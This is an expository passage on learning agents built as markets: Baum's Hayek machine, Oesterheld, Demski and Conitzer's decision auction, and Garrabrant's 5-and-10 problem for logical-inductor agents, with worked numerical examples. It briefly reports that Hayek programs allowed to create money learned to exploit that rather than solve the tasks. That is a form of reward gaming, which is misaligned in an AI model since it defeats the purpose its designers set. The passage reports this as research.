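These payments also make some freeloaders lose money. A rule that posts the right message without preparing the environment pays its bid but often gets nothing back, because the rule it calls on can't act. Other freeloaders can profit because the reward is shared equally. Suppose two rules are active when a reward of 90 arrives, and each gets 45. If a third rule with a bid of 5 joins them and interferes, the reward falls to 60 and each rule gets 20. The third rule makes a profit of 15, and the system as a whole loses 30.

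### Programs that buy the world

Eric Baum designed his Hayek machine to close this loophole. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes the first version and its test on a planning problem. In that version, a program's market price comes to approximate the future reward from using the program. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version that repeatedly auctions the whole world to a single program.

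In each auction, every program works out what it would do next and how much the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder buys the world from its previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives, and then sells the world in the next auction. For example, a program might buy the world for 40, make some progress and sell it for 55 to a program that finishes the task and collects 60. The first program makes a profit of 15 and the second makes 5.

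Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, give each copy its starting money and take about a tenth of its profits. Every program pays a small tax on the computation it uses. The system removes a program when its wealth falls below its starting money.

Baum required that money be conserved, so whatever one program pays, another receives. The programs as a group can then get richer only by drawing more reward from the environment. He also required that everything be owned by some program. An owner can refuse a bad sale by outbidding the buyer, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. Programs that trade foolishly go broke, and if programs make only profitable trades, a newcomer under these rules can earn money only by increasing the total reward.

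Baum and Durdanovic tested what happens without these rules. When programs could create money, they learned to exploit this instead of solving the problems. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. In other runs, Baum and Durdanovic violated ownership by picking each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, and the programs never solved problems with more than six blocks.

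In the main test, the system had to rearrange coloured blocks on three stacks until one matched a model stack. The best run of the intact system solved almost 90% of problems with a model stack of 200 blocks. Other learning methods handled stacks of eight blocks at most. Both figures depend on a built-in function that counts how many blocks are already correct, but without it the system still solved problems with stacks of about 50 blocks. Most of the thousand or so programs had learned to add blocks, a few removed wrong ones, and others declared the job finished.

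A 2026 project, *Economy of Minds*, applies the same design to AI agents. All the agents use one language model, but each has its own prompts, bid and wealth.

### Promises that a hypothesis has to pay for

Baum explains why such an economy might work, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to act well. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give guarantees for a simpler problem. An agent faces an endless series of decisions, and in each it chooses one of a finite number of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize only the current reward, so the theory doesn't cover plans in which one action prepares for another.

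The theory also assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't choose, because such rewards can lead to paradox. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths would know its choice in advance and see that the other option was better. No agent that knows its choice in advance can always choose the better option in this case.

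In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

- It must not overestimate in the long run. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must have no positive limit, so for any margin above zero, the average eventually stays below it.
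- It must have a good reason to reject any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent must test the hypothesis by choosing what it recommends, and the hypothesis's record on those tests must fall without limit.

A hypothesis's record is the sum, over the test rounds, of the reward minus the promise. If the reward is never below the promise, the record is at least zero, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the promises. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn at least that much on average.

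In the paradoxical decision, one hypothesis promises a reward of 0.5 and recommends the option that pays it. The agent therefore has to average at least 0.5, which it can do only by choosing that option almost every time. It doesn't need to estimate what the other option would have paid.

Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most when tested may follow a worse one, because some hypotheses may be tested on better options than others. Suppose each option is a number and the agent receives the number it chooses. One hypothesis always picks the largest number, and the agent tests it only when the options are 0.3 and 0.4. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5, and the agent tests it only when the options are 0.6 and 0.9. The worse hypothesis earns 0.6 per test and the better one earns 0.4. If hypotheses make promises, the better one can promise 0.4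 when the options are 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.9 when they are 0.6 and 0.9, and it will earn what it promised in both cases.

### The decision auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an auction can produce such an agent. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, and every hypothesis also receives a small allowance:

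winner's new wealth = old wealth + allowance + reward − bid.

The table shows three rounds with the same two options, the first paying 0.5 and the second nothing. The honest hypothesis starts with wealth of 1, recommends the first option and promises 0.5. The boastful one starts with wealth of 1.5, recommends the second option and promises 0.9. Each receives an allowance of 0.02 a round.

| Round | Boastful: wealth / bid | Honest: wealth / bid | Winner | Reward |
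|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.50 | Boastful | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 1.02 / 0.50 | Boastful | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 1.04 / 0.50 | Honest | 0.50 |

In round 2 the boastful hypothesis still promises 0.9 but can afford to bid only 0.62. By round 3 it has only its allowance left, because the agent overestimated by 0.90 and then by 0.62, and both losses came out of the hypothesis's wealth.

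The honest hypothesis pays 0.5 and receives 0.5, so its accurate promise earns it nothing beyond the allowance. If it promised 0.4 instead, it would make a profit of 0.1 each time it won, but a rival recommending the same option could outbid it by promising 0.45. Unlike in a Kelly market, wealth here only determines whether a hypothesis can back its promise. Wealth above 1 therefore has no effect, since no promise is higher than 1.

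### What the allowances must satisfy

Write A(n, i) for the allowance of hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total over time:

A(1, i) + A(2, i) + A(3, i) + … = ∞.

Without this condition, a good hypothesis could lose its money through bad luck and never bid again. The condition also makes rejections fair. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, it must have had too little wealth to bid the full amount it promised, so its wealth was below 1. Its wealth is its total allowance plus its net gains or losses in auctions, so it must have lost nearly all of that allowance. As the allowance grows without limit, the losses must too, and the record falls as the criterion requires.

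The allowances must also become negligible on average. If S(n) is the total given to all hypotheses in round n, then

(S(1) + S(2) + … + S(N)) / N → 0 as N grows.

This limits how much the agent can overestimate. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so wealth never becomes negative. If every hypothesis starts with nothing, the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the sum of the allowances. If the allowance in the example stayed at 0.02 forever, the boastful hypothesis could save up enough to win about once every 26 rounds, and the agent would lose 0.5 each time. When allowances shrink, the hypothesis wins less and less often but never stops winning entirely.

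Oesterheld and colleagues give A(n, i) = 1/(n × i²) as an example that meets both conditions. After 10,000 rounds, the allowances add up to about 16, or 0.0016 a round. But later hypotheses build up wealth extremely slowly. If the current winner always bids 0.5, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid it. Replacing n with its square root still meets both conditions and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the limit on the average overestimate after 10,000 rounds to about 0.033.

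For the auction to be computable, only finitely many hypotheses can have received an allowance by any given round. For example, hypothesis i might receive nothing until after round i. The agent can then ignore hypotheses that have no money yet. It needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, and unlike the logical induction algorithm, it doesn't have to search for prices. But it can't run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could simulate the agent, promise a reward of 1 and always recommend an option the agent wasn't going to choose, so the agent would never test it.

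### Lotteries and games

Suppose that in each decision, one option guarantees a minimum reward that an efficient program can calculate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those minimums. So nobody can keep taking money from the agent if it can decline to take part without losing anything.

A similar result holds for lotteries. If an option pays at random and an efficient program can calculate its expected reward, the agent will earn at least that much on average. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises slightly less than its expected reward, say 0.49 for a lottery worth 0.5. Each test adds an average of 0.01 to the hypothesis's record, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

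The lottery doesn't have to be truly random. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when the fixed payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above. The theory doesn't cover how the agent should choose the first time.

Two such agents playing a game against each other can reach a much wider range of outcomes. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. A player can guarantee 0.3 by defecting. Under the paper's folk theorem, each agent must average at least this amount, and for any pattern of play that gives both more, some pair of agents comes as close to that pattern as one likes. So two agents can learn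 to cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round.

For example, suppose both agents always estimate 0.5. In 90% of rounds, they cooperate and test nothing. In the other 10%, which the hypotheses can't predict, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other agent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting gets 0.3, and one that recommends cooperating gets 0. Each test lowers the tested hypothesis's record by at least 0.2, so both agents have grounds to reject every such hypothesis. The agents' rewards average at least 0.63, so their estimates of 0.5 aren't too high.

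But these tests are badly unrepresentative, because the agent never tests the claim "Defect and you will get 1" in the cooperative rounds, where it would be true. The theorem also allows agents to settle at just above 0.3 each, so it shows only that cooperation is possible. By contrast, methods that minimize regret always end up defecting in this game.

### When nobody can collect on the truth

An agent could instead take its beliefs from a logical inductor and choose the action with the highest expected value. This can fail even in a choice between $5 and $10. In one version of the problem, described in *5 and 10*, an agent reasons that it always takes the larger sum, so if it takes the $5, then $5 must be more than $10. It concludes that it should take the $5.

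Scott Garrabrant has shown how a trader's wealth can cause the same mistake. His agent asks a logical inductor how much value to expect if it takes the $5 and how much if it takes the $10. The true values are 0.5 and 1. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing. These bets are conditional, so everyone gets their money back if the agent doesn't take the $10.

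The agent assigns an expected value of 0.5 to the $5 and about 0 to the $10, so it takes the $5. The pessimist's bets about the $5 are correct, and all bets about the $10 are called off. Suppose an accurate trader pays 2 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if the $10 turned out to be worth 1. That bet is called off too, and the trader gets its 2 cents back. After a thousand rounds, the accurate trader has made nothing and the pessimist has lost nothing, so the pessimist can keep the price wrong forever.

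No trader can exploit these prices, so the logical induction criterion allows them. Traders can bet against the pessimist's error, unlike Ben's false belief about snow, but the pessimist's bets stop the agent from ever taking the action that would reveal the error.

In this simple case, the inductor could avoid the problem by proving what the $10 is worth before the agent chooses, if its prices reflect the proof immediately. That doesn't help when the agent has to learn an action's value from experience.

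The decision auction avoids the trap because traders can use wealth to get an action taken but not to veto one. If a hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1, that promise is always accurate, so the agent must learn to follow it. A hypothesis that is pessimistic about the $10 can delay this only by promising too much for the $5. If it promises 1, it loses 0.5 each time it wins the auction, so even a starting wealth of 100 would last only about 200 rounds. But the agent must also keep testing hypotheses that promise too much, and outside the theory, following one of their recommendations might do permanent damage.

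### The costs of exploration

The usual remedy for an agent based on a logical inductor is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action regardless of what it expects. If it takes the $10 in 1% of rounds, the accurate trader who buys at 2 cents gains 98 cents about ten times in a thousand rounds. The pessimist keeps losing money, and the agent eventually takes the $10 in about 99% of rounds. The agent has to actually take the $10, because the bets would still be called off if the market merely expected it with a probability of 1%.

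Random exploration is dangerous if some actions are disastrous. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a fatal action at each decision has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 10,000 decisions.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring an action, because taking an action at random differs from choosing it. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent receives the sum it takes plus a bonus based on the probability the inductor assigned to its taking the $5. If the bonus is $100 times that probability, an agent that takes the $5 99% of the time receives about $104 a round, and one that takes the $10 99% of the time receives about $11. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same whichever sum an exploring agent takes. The agent therefore learns that taking the $10 brings in $5 more, and ends up receiving about $11 a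 round.

For a similar reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent gains from them.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to making randomness a requirement of rationality, partly because an agent might lack a source of randomness that its environment can't predict. They also object to judging an agent by its regret about the options it didn't take. Suppose an agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 but could have had 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that never takes it gets 0.25 and has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with randomization could still be used to build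 agents that meet the paper's own criterion.

### Is the agent mistaken, or does it prefer the $5?

A 2026 proposal interprets Garrabrant's example differently. The agent keeps taking the $5 because of which trader started with most of the money. In the logical induction algorithm, starting weights depend on the order in which the traders are listed, and the proposal treats this order as a source of preferences. On this view, the agent strongly prefers the $5, and a utility function that ranks the $10 higher doesn't describe it. Someone who wants an agent that takes the $10 can list the traders in a different order.

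This has some appeal as a way of describing behaviour. All orders satisfy the same standard of rationality, so differences in order could explain why equally rational agents act differently. Also, if a preference is only a device for predicting what an agent will do, it is nothing more than the pattern of the agent's choices.

But the pattern would change if the agent learned a fact. One agent might dislike $10 notes, while another wrongly believes they are worthless. Both take the $5 every time. If someone makes each of them take the $10 for a while, the first will go back to the $5, and the second will learn that it was wrong and switch. Garrabrant's agent is like the second. It already compares expected values and takes the higher one, so if enough trials bankrupted the pessimist, it would choose the $10 without changing what it maximizes.
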